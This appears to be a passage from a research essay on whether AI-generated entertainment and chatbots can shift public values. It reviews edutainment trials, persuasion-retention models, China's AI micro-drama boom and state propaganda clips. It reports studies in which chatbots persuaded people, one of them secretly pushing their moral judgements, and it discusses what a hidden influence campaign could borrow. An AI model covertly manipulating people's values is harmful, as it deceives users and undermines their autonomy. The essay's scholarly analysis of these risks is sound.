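GiveWell still judged the evidence weak. Dodoma was not chosen at random, and it had more electricity, more radios and better access to family planning than the other areas. Similar programmes also aired throughout the country. In the area with the serial, the share of people with family planning services in their village rose from 45% to 78% between 1993 and 1997, which could have increased contraceptive use even without the serial.

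The last row of the table, desired family size, comes closest to measuring a value. Desired family size fell slightly more in Dodoma, which did not have the serial, than in the area that did. If the serial worked, it seems to have helped people have the families they already wanted. CI Global's *Effects of an Entertainment-Education Radio Soap Opera on Family Planning*, a summary of the research, says the serial's title carries the implicit message "let's control our lives", which fits that result well.

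### Randomised trials in Rwanda, Uganda and Nigeria

Paluck's trial of *Musekeweya* assigned communities at random, which avoided the Dodoma problem. Of the 480 participants, 69% said at least one relative had died in the genocide.

The serial did not significantly shift listeners' beliefs in the intended direction on any of seven statements about violence, marriage and trauma. Listeners became slightly less likely to think that traumatised people can recover. In group discussions, they blamed violence on "evil people" more often than the comparison groups did (17.4% of comments against 4.9%), although the serial taught that ordinary people become violent.

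Paluck classed a second set of statements as norms, and responses to four of the five shifted as intended. Listeners were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree, that they should talk about painful experiences, and that it isn't naive to trust. Behaviour changed too. At the end of the year, researchers gave each community a stereo and quietly recorded how its members decided who should look after it. In the comparison groups, someone usually proposed handing it to the local authority, and everybody agreed. Paluck counted one dissenting opinion and one remark about the group's ability to cooperate across the six comparison groups, and seven of each across the six groups that had followed *Musekeweya*. These numbers are small, but a difference this consistent would arise by chance only about one time in fifty.

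Paluck concludes that it may be easier to change behaviour through norms than through beliefs. The later Ugandan trial, described in Green, Wilke and Cooper's *Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure* (2020), was designed to test a similar idea. The researchers had already tried videos that presented wife-beating as illegal and wrong, but viewers' attitudes hadn't changed. They suspected the bigger problem was that people didn't speak up about the violence. In their surveys, 86% of the comparison group thought people should intervene if a man beats his wife every evening, but 62% of women expected to be called a gossip if they reported a neighbour.

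The new drama contrasted two villages. In one, a neighbour and relatives know that a man is beating his wife, nobody speaks out, and she dies. In the other, a woman tells her parents, who believe her and get help from the women's representative on the village council. Green and colleagues showed the drama as three short videos during free screenings of Hollywood films, over six weekends in 2016. The trial covered 112 villages, and 48 of them saw these videos. The rest saw the films alone or with videos on other subjects. Interviewers visited two and eight months later, saying they were conducting an unrelated opinion poll.

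Viewers were no less likely to say that a husband may hit a disobedient wife. But women who had attended were more willing to report a beating, by about 9 percentage points after two months and 13 after eight, from under 40% at the start. They were 11 points less likely to expect people to scold them for gossiping. They also became more willing to go to the police, even though the police didn't appear in the videos. The effects on men were smaller and less certain. A follow-up experiment, *Reducing Violence against Women in Uganda through Video Dramas* (Cooper, Green and Wilke, 2020), suggests that the videos worked by making women's allegations more credible.

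Green and colleagues also report that violence fell. In the comparison villages, 21% of women said that they or another woman in their household had suffered any violence in the past six months. The share was five percentage points lower in the treated villages. This is the trial's weakest result, though its supporters quote it most readily. The researchers hadn't listed that measure in their advance plan, and the closest measure they had listed, the number of incidents, didn't fall significantly. Reports from village health volunteers showed no effect and barely correlated with what the women said. Green and colleagues acknowledge that the fall could be a fluke and call for a replication.

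Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco tested *MTV Shuga*, a glossy television drama about young people, sex and HIV, in southern Nigeria. The sample was 4,986 people aged 18 to 25 at 80 screening locations, according to a summary by the research network J-PAL. Some watched *Shuga* and others watched a drama without an educational message. Eight months later, *Shuga* viewers were about twice as likely to have been tested for HIV, and the women among them had fewer sexually transmitted infections. The effects were stronger among viewers who reported being more involved in the story, as the theory of transportation predicts.

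The researchers also told some *Shuga* viewers more about what other young people thought, and let some of them bring friends, but neither made a detectable difference. They concluded that the drama worked mainly by informing people, which is nearly the opposite of what Paluck found in Rwanda.

### Norms or beliefs

The wider evidence doesn't support the claim, common in textbook accounts of the Rwandan result, that the media change people's perceptions of what others think but not their own convictions. In the meta-analysis by Rahmani and colleagues, beliefs changed most and perceived norms least. In rural Tanzania, Donald Green and colleagues played villagers a two-hour drama and found that both attitudes and perceived norms had shifted two weeks later (*A Radio Drama's Effects on Attitudes Toward Early and Forced Marriage*, 2023).

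Part of the confusion is about words. Like the statement about marriage, most of the norm statements on which responses shifted in Rwanda may reflect what a listener thinks is right as much as what her neighbours expect. Listeners seem to have changed their minds about how to act but not about what causes violence.

The way the lessons reached listeners may explain some of this. In Paluck's account, the wise man lectured other characters about violence, while two young lovers from opposing communities showed what dissent looked like by defying their leaders. A listener could get absorbed in the love story and still argue with the wise man's lectures. If so, the trial compared lectures with drama as much as it compared beliefs with norms, and the drama had more effect.

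Audiences' prior experience probably matters more. Rwandans had lived through the events the serial tried to explain. One man rejected its message that violence builds gradually, saying "it fell upon us like a sudden rain". Few Ugandan women had ever reported a beating, so most could only guess how their neighbours would react. Many young Nigerians may have known little about HIV testing. Across the three countries, the dramas had the most effect where audiences had the least experience of their own to compare them with.

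That would make parents' views on obedience hard to change with stories, since parents have plenty of experience with children. Stories could have more influence on teenagers, who have never raised a child, and on subjects that most people know mainly from fiction, such as courtrooms and foreign countries. None of these trials was designed to test this idea, and it may fit their results only because it was proposed afterwards.

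### What a hidden campaign could borrow

Nobody in these trials was trying to influence people in secret. *Shuga*'s partners included the Gates Foundation, the World Bank and a Nigerian government agency. In Uganda, a voiceover at the end of the drama urged viewers to speak out. Viewers who knew that someone wanted to change their behaviour still changed it. This suggests a story can work without a hidden purpose, but it doesn't show how much hiding the purpose would add. Researchers could test this by telling only half the audience who had paid for a drama and why, although the other half might reasonably object when they found out.

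Audiences could also accept the aims. Most Ugandans already thought that someone should stop severe beatings. Rwandan custom had long celebrated marriage between groups, and Paluck suspects that campaigns do best when they reinforce ideas that already have some momentum in a culture. The researchers in Uganda twice tried and failed to change the common view that a husband may hit a disobedient wife. A foreign government would probably find it just as hard to make a public despise its own elections.

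But a campaigner can introduce an unpopular idea gradually. Paluck describes how the Rwandan station RTLM began in 1993 as talk radio and gradually added jokes and commentary against the Tutsi minority, before it encouraged the killing in 1994. An international tribunal convicted its founders. RTLM's separate effect is hard to estimate, because nobody ran an experiment on it and it broadcast during a civil war in which officials and armed men were also urging people to kill. It does show that people can use entertaining radio for aims much worse than family planning. A campaign for obedience could be less gradual, because many people already approve of obedience and few would object to a serial about well-behaved children.

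A campaign would also need local knowledge. Ugandan screenwriters wrote the videos in Luganda, the local language, and 84% of people who watched them in a separate survey said the events could have happened in their village. *Musekeweya* used local proverbs and songs. Teams with time and money can do this for a few places, but a generic story sent to a hundred countries would lose much of this local detail. How much of it AI can supply cheaply depends on the models.

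A campaign might not need many episodes. The Rwandan and first Tanzanian serials ran for a year or more, which fits Sabido's view that characters should change slowly. But the Ugandan videos lasted less than 25 minutes in total, and the drama about forced marriage took two hours. Two weeks after the broadcast of another short radio drama in Tanzania, about HIV, Green and colleagues (2021) found that it had made listeners more likely to prefer hypothetical election candidates who promised better treatment. Short dramas can evidently change specific attitudes, though nobody has compared short and long versions of the same story in these places.

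Audiences in the trials had less choice than audiences at home. Research assistants brought *Musekeweya* to listeners every month, along with drinks, and Ugandans who wanted to see *Pirates of the Caribbean* had to sit through the videos or walk out. Viewers on a streaming service can switch to something else, so a campaigner there would have to keep them watching, as makers of commercial entertainment are good at doing.

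To change values, a story would have to affect judgements well beyond its own plot. The best example is the Tanzanian drama about forced marriage, after which villagers also became more supportive of gender equality in general. Donald Green, who worked on that study as well as the Rwandan and Ugandan projects and the 2025 meta-analysis, had little reason to expect such a broad change, because he had not seen a clear one in Rwanda or Uganda. When his team returned to the Tanzanian villages fifteen months later, the effects had shrunk, and the change they still report concerned early and forced marriage, which was the drama's subject.

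## Whether small effects add up or fade

Most trials of stories measured what one story, or a short series, had done within a few weeks or months. To estimate the effect of thousands of episodes over years, a rough start is to multiply three things:

total influence = strength per exposure × retention × number of exposures

Strength is how far one episode shifts a viewer's values, and retention is the share of that shift that remains at a later date. Suppose each episode of the obedience serials shifts a viewer's values by 0.001 standard deviations, far too little for any experiment to detect. If she watches 1,000 episodes over three years and retains a tenth of each shift on average, her values end up 0.1 standard deviations from where they would otherwise have been.

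Ben Tappin, who studies persuasion at the London School of Economics, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers have focused too much on how persuasive messages are. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but even very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. This is a reason to worry about entertainment, which people watch for hours. But how much of an effect persists over three years can also vary enormously.

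### A ceiling on the total

The formula treats all episodes alike, although the viewer saw some last night and others three years ago. A better model goes month by month. Each month she keeps a share p of the shift she already had, and that month's viewing adds d standard deviations:

new total = p × old total + d

The more she has accumulated, the more she loses each month, so the total levels off once the monthly loss, (1 − p) × total, equals the monthly gain, d. This happens when

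total = d / (1 − p)

If p is 0.4, the ceiling is d / 0.6, or about 1.7 times the effect of a single month. If p is 0.95, the ceiling is d / 0.05, or 20 times that effect.

| Months of viewing | Total if p = 0.4 | Total if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 d | 1.0 d |
| 3 | 1.6 d | 2.9 d |
| 12 | 1.7 d | 9.2 d |
| 36 | 1.7 d | 16.8 d |
| No limit | 1.7 d | 20 d |

With a monthly push of 0.02 standard deviations, the total shift can reach at most about 0.03 standard deviations in the first case and 0.4 in the second. If everyone watched, support for a view held by 50% of the public would rise to 51% in the first case and to about 66% in the second.

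The hypothetical example in section two compared a conversation that moves an attitude by 0.2 with a nightly episode that moves it by 0.002. If viewers lose 60% of the effect each month, the combined effect of the episodes never exceeds about 0.07. If they lose 5%, it passes 0.2 in less than four months.

An effect that fades quickly can still do harm, because most people never stop watching entertainment. If 40% of the shift in a viewer's values carries over from each month to the next (p = 0.4), her values stay slightly shifted for as long as she keeps watching and return to normal within a few months of stopping. If 95% carries over (p = 0.95), half the shift remains more than a year after she stops.

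Cultivation surveys can't show which value of p is right, because they compare people who have already been watching for years. At best, they measure the ceiling. If the average difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between heavy and light viewers is entirely causal, it could come from an extra monthly push of 0.13 with p = 0.4, or of 0.011 with p = 0.95. To tell these apart, researchers have to expose people to something and measure the effect again later.

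### What remains of a conversation with AI

Some of the best recent data on how long persuasion lasts come from a study of political chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked British adults how much they agreed with a political statement before and after a chatbot tried to persuade them. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 each moved people about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 7 points for a 200-word message written by the same model. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. A month after the GPT-4o conversations, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

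Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI models were more persuasive than champion debaters, professional canvassers and ordinary people on ten British policy questions. In September 2026 they asked the participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 answered, a median of ten months after the conversation. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

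A constant loss of 60% a month can't explain the AI result. After ten months it would leave about one ten-thousandth of the effect (0.4¹⁰), or 0.001 points instead of 1.9. A constant loss of about 17% a month would fit the ten-month figure, but it would leave 83% after one month, about twice what the earlier study found. The results fit better if most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts. A third experiment, *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), also suggests a fast early loss. A five-minute chat with a bot representing the other party made Americans warmer towards their political opponents by d = 0.46, but a week later the effect was 0.15.

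These studies used different models, issues and participants, so drawing one curve through them is hard to justify. The ten-month follow-up was not part of the original plan, and its margin of error is wide, from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The remaining effect could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 26% of the original.

Even a small permanent effect would change the total substantially. If 15% of each month's effect is permanent, and the rest fades fast enough that 40% of the original effect remains after a month, the fading part levels off at about 1.2 d, while the permanent part keeps growing by 0.15 d every month. After three years the total is 6.6 d, four times the ceiling for p = 0.4. More than four-fifths of that total comes from the permanent part, which researchers could not have distinguished from slow fading in a one-month study.

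This calculation assumes that the remaining effect is permanent and that the thirtieth month of similar content adds as much as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues say that future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of 770 Italian adults who talked with AI models in four waves, may help to answer this for conversations, but serials would need a separate test.

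The remaining effect may not extend to behaviour. In the 2026 project, AI persuaded people to give Save the Children an average of 21 pence more from a £1 bonus than a comparison group did. When the researchers gave them another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they donated.

Moral judgements are closer to values than policy opinions are, and two small studies suggest that changes in them may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. The participants then discussed half of the acts, for five minutes each, with a chatbot that secretly tried to shift their ratings. Where it argued for leniency,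 the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted and even grew.

That conclusion is too strong, because some of the chatbot's effect faded within two weeks. The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and high or low ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer again. To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked at acts that participants had also rated harshly but had not discussed. Those ratings held steady on the day, so the immediate effect is probably real. But they fell over the next two weeks while ratings of the discussed acts stayed about the same, so the gap between the two narrowed. By then, the chatbot's overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers had disappeared.

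In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked with models that favoured either duties and rules or good consequences, and their views shifted towards those of the model. Two weeks later, the shift towards duties had partly faded, but the shift towards consequences had not. A general preference for rules over results is closer to a value than an opinion about one manager is. However, the duties group had only about 60 people, and two weeks is too short to show whether the remaining effects would last or slowly fade.

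### What remains of a story

Many psychologists would expect the effects of stories to fade faster than those of arguments. According to standard theories of persuasion, people keep a new opinion longer if they have thought hard about the reasons for it, and someone absorbed in a story is not thinking about reasons in that way.

In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) found that false claims in a story affected readers' beliefs more after two weeks than immediately. They gave 58 people a 19-page story about a staged kidnapping, in which characters make claims about the real world in passing. Half of these claims were false, for example that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Another 23 people read an unrelated story. On a nine-point scale, the false claims reduced belief in the truth by 0.34 points among participants questioned straight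 after reading and by 0.61 points among those questioned two weeks later.

Psychologists call such a delayed increase a sleeper effect. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues distinguish it from a "relative" sleeper effect, in which two messages both lose influence but one loses it more slowly. The usual explanation for a real increase is that people at first discount a claim because of its source, then forget the source but remember the claim. Appel and Richter did not test this explanation, but it fits Shrum's finding that heavy viewers give less skewed estimates after a reminder about television. In the model, a sleeper effect means that p is above 1 for a while.

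The evidence that the effect grows over time is thin. The rise from 0.34 to 0.61 is small enough to be chance. The result is statistically significant only because readers who answered later also believed the true claims slightly more, which widened the gap between the two. It also concerns facts that readers had no reason to check, so it may not apply to values. A parent is unlikely to forget that she disagrees about obedience as easily as she forgets where she read something about exercise.

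*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 experiments that compared a single story with a message in another form, such as a brochure. Stories had an advantage of d = 0.14 immediately and 0.16 at follow-up, an average of 62 days later. Oschatz and Marker conclude that the effects of stories and of the other messages fade together. But if both had faded by 60%, for example, the advantage would also have shrunk by 60%, to about 0.06. Because it didn't shrink, stories must have kept an effect of at least about 0.16, unless the other messages had backfired.

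That would be good retention for a single story, but the figure is uncertain. The advantage fell by 0.002 for every extra day before the follow-up. Oschatz and Marker call this close to zero, but over two months it adds up to 0.12, most of the advantage. For fictional stories alone, the delayed advantage was only 0.08 and may have been zero. Nearly all the experiments were about health.

The trials of edutainment are also inconclusive, since the effects on Ugandan women persisted for eight months but those of the Tanzanian drama on forced marriage shrank. A reasonable guess is that stories have lasting effects about as often as arguments do, and that the size of those effects depends heavily on the subject.

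### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

These experiments tested one message or a few conversations. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), the American political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla changed what people watched for a month. As they explained to the research network EGAP in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they used data from smart televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, a conservative channel, and very little of its more liberal rivals. They randomly chose some of those willing to take part and paid them $15 an hour to watch CNN during September 2020. The median participant was paid for seven hours a week. Quizzes about the programmes showed that participants were watching.

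Three days after the payments ended, the CNN group knew different facts from the comparison group and considered different issues important. Its members rated Donald Trump about three points lower on a warmth scale, but they were no less likely to vote for him. Columbia Journalism Review reports that their party loyalty and their attitudes to race, climate change and policing had not changed. Two months later, most had stopped watching CNN and the changes in opinion had faded.

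About 28 hours of viewing changed what people knew and slightly changed how they felt about one politician, but did not change their more settled commitments. This is evidence against the idea that a few weeks of different entertainment could alter anyone's values, but it is weaker evidence about a few years. The participants went back to Fox, so nobody can tell how much of the change faded by itself and how much Fox reversed. Broockman told Poynter (2022) that partisan media are powerful partly because their audiences don't want to watch anything else. People who like their serials don't usually switch to the opposite kind after a month, so for them, how large the effect can grow matters more than how fast it fades.

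### What could limit the build-up or add to it

The model adds the same d every month, no matter how much the viewer's outlook has already changed. In practice the effect should weaken as her outlook approaches the one the stories present, because someone who already thinks obedient children do best learns little from another story about one. Even with perfect retention, her outlook would then stop changing once it roughly matched that of the stories. Mainstreaming implies a similar stopping point, and the quick, lasting fall in Brazilian births after Globo arrived also fits this pattern.

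Small effects also add up less when other influences oppose them. Other programmes, teachers and grandparents all shape the same values, and the overall change depends on their combined effect. This may partly explain why the 754 political advertisements did so little. A pattern that runs through most of what people watch would meet less opposition than a campaign does. If so, the number of programmes that share a slant matters more than how persuasive any one of them is.

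People can also tire of a message. In an experiment described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People inclined to distrust scientific authority found the messages more exhausting each time and became less willing to support action, while those inclined to trust it found the messages easier to read and became more willing. Repetition can therefore push people's views further apart while the average hardly changes. Skurka and Keating (2024) point out in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* that theories of repetition mostly don't specify when such negative reactions begin. Both studies used openly persuasive messages. With entertainment, a viewer who tires of one serial is more likely to switch to another, which may well have the same pattern.

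Other people can make a shift larger. If the viewer comes to think that her neighbours prize obedience, she may praise it more herself, and they may then conclude the same about her. She may also retell the plots to people who never watch. This reinforcement works like extra retention, and it matters more when retention is already high. Raising p from 0.40 to 0.43 increases the ceiling only from 1.67 d to 1.75 d, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.98 increases the ceiling from 20 d to 50 d. If effects on values do last, their eventual size will therefore be very hard to predict, because it will depend heavily on small differences in how much people talk to each other.

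Age probably matters as well, given how much values change in youth and how long Mediaset's effects on children lasted.

### Whether adults change or generations replace one another

Sociologists have studied whether changes in people's attitudes last, though not in research on entertainment. Suppose interviewers ask a woman about obedience three times at two-year intervals, and she rates it more highly the second time than the first. Her third answer should stay near the second if she has changed her mind, but return to her usual level if she was influenced by a bad week with her children. Kiley and Vaisey, in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), turned this reasoning into a statistical test. They call the lasting change active updating and the return to a usual level settled dispositions.

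Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, using interviews from 2006 to 2014. The results were mixed but fit settled dispositions somewhat better. When they tried another method on more than 500 questions, the evidence for settled dispositions was stronger. According to a later paper, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, researchers in the field have generally concluded that some adults change substantially but lasting change is uncommon.

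*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) disputes this conclusion, arguing that it comes from studies that followed people for too short a time and that longer ones show changes after major life events. The fall in support for obedience among Britons born before the war also fits the conclusion badly.

These results are also hard to apply to entertainment. Someone who has watched similar programmes for twenty years would already have been influenced by them as much as she could be. Her answers would hardly change from one interview to the next, so stable values do not rule out a strong influence that has been constant for a long time. The results do show that the ordinary variety in what adults watch and hear over four years rarely changes their values much.

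If Kiley and Vaisey are broadly right, entertainment would change public values mainly through the people who grow up with it. Suppose AI serials shift the views of each new generation by 0.2 standard deviations and don't affect existing adults. Adult life lasts about 60 years, so roughly one adult in 60 is replaced each year. After ten years, a sixth of adults would have grown up with the serials, and the public average would have moved by only 0.03 standard deviations. A view held by half the country would have gained about eight percentage points among the youngest adults but only about one point overall, which is too small for an ordinary poll to detect. The change would be just as slow to reverse, because the people who grew up with the serials would keep most of the shift for life.

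## How much entertainment AI makes and who steers it

AI serials with a mass audience already exist, mostly in China. They are micro-dramas, made for phone screens, with very short episodes that usually end on a cliffhanger. Zhang (2026) reports in *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* that producers released about 490,000 micro-dramas in the first nine months of 2026, about 15 times as many as in all of 2025, and made more than 90% of the new titles with AI. The format has more than 850 million cumulative users in China, presumably counting everyone who has ever tried it. But Huang Qiang, a vice president of the technology company Kunlun Tech, counts only about 2,450 of the 490,000, or 0.5%, as hits.

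One of the hits is *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, in which five modern soldiers land in medieval China with rifles and a dwindling supply of ammunition. Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) describes the six people who make it, including a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker. The series premiered on 22 August 2026. By mid-November it had 1,000 episodes of under two minutes each and more than 4 billion views, or about 4 million per episode. Someone who watched every episode would have spent up to 33 hours watching in under three months. That is slightly more time than the Fox viewers spent watching CNN without changing their settled commitments.

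Low costs explain much of the boom. Xu (2026), in *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year*, cites an estimate that a 100-minute production made with AI costs 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $7,500 to $15,000), while one made with actors and cameras costs 500,000 to 1 million yuan. According to Xinhua, a team can finish a 100-episode AI series in three days.

### Titles made and titles watched

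Official counts differ on how much of the output is AI-made. The figures below come from Xu and from Lu (2026), in *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas*.

| Period in 2026 | New titles | AI share | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 128,000 | 95% | Industry association |
| April–June | 239,000 | 64% | Industry association |
| January–August | 430,000 | over 90% | Broadcasting regulator |
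| January–October | nearly 550,000 | over 94% | Broadcasting regulator |

Xu points out that these figures can't all be right if everyone means the same thing by an AI drama. On the association's figures, the AI share through August would be at most 79% even if every title released in July and August was made with AI. Xu suspects that the two bodies classify animated comic dramas differently. Either way, AI accounts for most new titles.

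AI dramas accounted for far less of the viewing, at least early in the year. Xu reports that the association put their share of "core plays" at 4% in the first quarter, but treats the figure only as an order of magnitude because it comes second-hand and without a definition. According to the analytics firm DataEye, there were about 50 AI titles for every live-action one around the Spring Festival, but the live-action titles drew 25 times as many plays in total, which also puts AI's share at about 4% (1/26).

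The share has probably grown since then, because *Armed into the Song Dynasty* didn't exist in the first quarter. Xinhua puts the audience for AI dramas in China at 600 million or more. Hongguo, a drama app owned by ByteDance, had 168 million daily users in July, about twice as many as a year earlier, though that includes people watching live-action dramas. On Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, 1,055 of the AI and comic dramas added in the first half of the year each passed 100 million plays, for a total of at least 105 billion.

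None of these figures measures hours watched. A play may last two minutes or two seconds, but cultivation depends on how long people are exposed to a pattern. The safest conclusion is that hundreds of millions of people have watched some AI drama and that an unknown share of them watch a lot.

Some viewers watch a lot of AI-generated drama. ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026) quotes Oksana, a 26-year-old actress who lost most of her work to AI dramas and is now "obsessed" with them. She watches series of 200 or 300 episodes and falls asleep with the sound on, although she finds AI content formulaic and tiresome after a while.

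### The spread abroad

Micro-dramas are also a growing business outside China. Yicai Global's *AI Cuts Costs in USD6 Billion Overseas Short Drama Market* (2026) reports that DataEye expects overseas revenue to exceed $6 billion in 2026, about 50% more than in 2025. One app, NetShort, has about 80 million monthly users. Two others, VibeShort and StoryReel, specialise in AI dramas and were among the top 15 by revenue within about six months of launching. Huang's *Romance and suspense are carrying Chinese AI micro-dramas abroad* (2026) reports that DataEye forecasts $650 million for AI and animated dramas alone, up from $100 million, so they would earn roughly a tenth of the total.

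American viewers can already watch some of these series. *AI-Generated Microdramas Are Real — and Thriving Under Our Noses* (Patton, 2026) reports that an hour of such content costs about $20,000 to make. A YouTube executive told Yicai Global that audiences worldwide had not fully embraced AI content and that some users complained about it. Producers also find foreign viewers harder to win over than Chinese ones.

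Interactive characters may matter more in the long run than serials. Most American teenagers have already tried them, and these conversations don't appear in any count of titles or plays.

### Governments as commissioners

Entertainment on this scale could come to favour certain values in four ways. A government or campaign could commission it for that purpose, a platform's ranking system could promote some themes over others, a model's default leanings could affect all its stories, or users could request stories that reinforce their existing tastes. The evidence is strongest for commissioning.

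The most widely seen example comes from Iran. Explosive Media, an outlet in Tehran, began in June 2025 with one-minute Farsi videos that used human presenters and drew little attention. On 7 March 2026, a week after American and Israeli strikes on Iran began, it switched to English-language AI animations with Lego-style figures, many of them mocking Donald Trump. *Explosive Media*, a report by RRM Canada, a Canadian government unit that monitors foreign information operations, estimates that at least 83 million users, and probably 200 million, saw the videos that month. The report uses "users" and "views" almost interchangeably, so the number of people may be much lower. Less than 5% of the views came from accounts in Iran or Russia. In a BBC interview republished by MyJoyOnline, one of the makers said the team had fewer than ten people.

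The makers changed the language, style and intended audience at the same time, just as a war was making people curious, so it is hard to tell how much of this success came from AI. But AI did let a very small team produce animation quickly enough to keep up with the news.

Explosive Media says it is independent, but RTÉ reports that a spokesperson told the BBC the Iranian government was a "customer". RRM Canada thinks the outlet is probably linked to Saeed Jalili, a senior security official. A man who closely resembles one of the outlet's regular presenters worked on Jalili's 2024 presidential campaign, and Jalili's Telegram account later directed followers to him at Explosive Media.

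In March 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, released a five-minute AI animation under its own name. In the style of a martial-arts film, it shows a White Eagle representing the United States making war on a Persian Cat. Meredith Chen reports in *White eagles and Persian cats* that it went viral and that users made their own sequels. Hoodline (2026), citing another outlet, reports that a copy with English subtitles passed a million views on X within days. A China analyst told DW that AI makes official narratives "much more palatable" to local audiences than dry television coverage.

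Other countries have used AI clips too. Global Times' *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026) reports that the White House posted AI-generated videos during the same war, some of which set footage of airstrikes to popular short-video effects. Global Times is a Chinese state outlet with an obvious interest in the story. Meduza's *A six-fingered Leonardo DiCaprio and the creature from Ridley Scott's 'Alien'* (2026) describes an AI clip, posted by a Telegram channel in Russia, of a six-fingered DiCaprio stuffing a ballot box. The clip warned viewers that videos of election violations might be AI-generated. A joke like that could make people doubt genuine footage as well as fake.

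All of these are planted messages about a current event, and most viewers would recognise them as political. They resemble the 754 political advertisements more than the obedience serials, except that people chose to share them. The figures measure only reach, and a person who laughs at a Lego Trump may not change her views. These examples are therefore weak evidence that AI entertainment changes values.

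These cases may also be a poor sample of what governments do. RRM Canada had a presenter's face and a politician's Telegram account to work from. A ministry that quietly paid for a romance in which the dutiful daughter marries well would leave fewer traces, and nobody would have much reason to look for them. That doesn't mean any ministry has done so.

A deputy head of China's broadcasting regulator says that Chinese micro-dramas hold over 80% of the overseas market, and wants them to help increase the influence of Chinese culture (Zhu 2026, *微短剧市场规模突破千亿元，广电总局回应AI短剧治理*). But romance makes up more than 70% of global micro-drama viewing, according to Huang. Women aged 45 to 64 in Europe and the United States particularly like stories about domineering chief executives and marriages of convenience. If these stories affect anyone's values, the effect may be very different from what the Chinese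 government intended.

### Ranking as guidance

Producers release about 1,800 new titles a day, so someone or something has to decide which ones people see. Fu Mingdong, deputy head of the regulator's research academy, said at a conference in November that recommendation algorithms should do more than maximise clicks, because deciding which content gets traffic is a form of guidance. Officials who want more control over platforms have an interest in saying this, but it is true, since a system that only maximises clicks still favours some stories over others.

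A ranking system's small preference can have a large effect when so few titles succeed. Suppose half of 500,000 titles reward obedience and half reward defiance. If the system gives the obedience titles a 0.6% chance of becoming hits and the others 0.4%, there will be 1,500 obedience hits and 1,000 defiance hits. Then 60% of the stories people watch reward obedience, although nobody changed or removed a script. A random sample of scripts would still show an even split, so message system analysis of a platform like this has to weight each title by how much people watched it.

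Chinese platforms and officials openly influence what gets seen. Xu reports that the regulator's policy is to support live-action dramas with funding, algorithms and awards, and to hold the volume of AI dramas steady while improving their quality. Chen Xi (2026), in *China's micro-drama users surpass 800 million as market tops 100 billion yuan*, adds that the regulator also guides platforms to open live-action sections. By mid-September, platforms had taken down 68,000 titles in a campaign against vulgar, pirated and otherwise harmful content. More than 90% of those titles were AI-made, according to Xu. However, the video platform Kuaishou offers extra exposure to AI work it considers good, so companies and officials don't always promote the same kind of work.

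This is a documented case of steering by format and by official ideas of quality. It doesn't show that a ranking system has favoured obedience, tradition or any other value. To find that out, an outsider would need to know what each title was about, how often the platform recommended it and how many people watched it.

### A default lean in the model

A default lean would matter most if a few models wrote most of the stories. Xu cites a column estimating that about 95% of short-drama producers use Seedance, ByteDance's video model, but Xinhua says no single model dominates and names several rivals. Both could be true, since a studio can use more than one model.

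Seedance generates video, and "made with AI" can mean that a person wrote the plot and a model drew it, or that a producer adapted an existing novel. A video model could still have its own bias, for example in how it depicts a boss or a villain when the script doesn't specify their appearance. But the script determines what happens in the story, such as whether an obedient child prospers. The claim that AI made 94% of China's micro-dramas is therefore weak evidence of who decided how they end.

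Language models seem to be involved in that part of the work as well. The founder of NetShort's parent company told Yicai Global that scripts used to score between 50 and 85 points, while drafts written with AI help now score at least 75. He didn't explain the scoring. Producers would want a higher minimum, but it could also mean that the scripts are becoming more alike. Zhang describes another company, Huace Film & TV, whose in-house model takes about half an hour to assess whether a very long novel is worth adapting. A model used this way could influence which stories get adapted by regularly rating one kind of novel higher, even if it wrote none of the scripts. Neither example shows that this has happened, and only a comparison of the stories themselves could.

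### Stories to order

Viewers influence the micro-dramas they watch, though they don't yet design them. The makers of *Armed into the Song Dynasty* can produce 100 episodes a week and use viewers' reactions to refine later ones. A television writer in 1980 had to wait for ratings and letters. If viewers cheer when an insubordinate soldier gets what he deserves, the makers can add more scenes like it within days. The serial would then gradually come to confirm what its audience already liked, which is Klapper's reinforcement with a much shorter delay.

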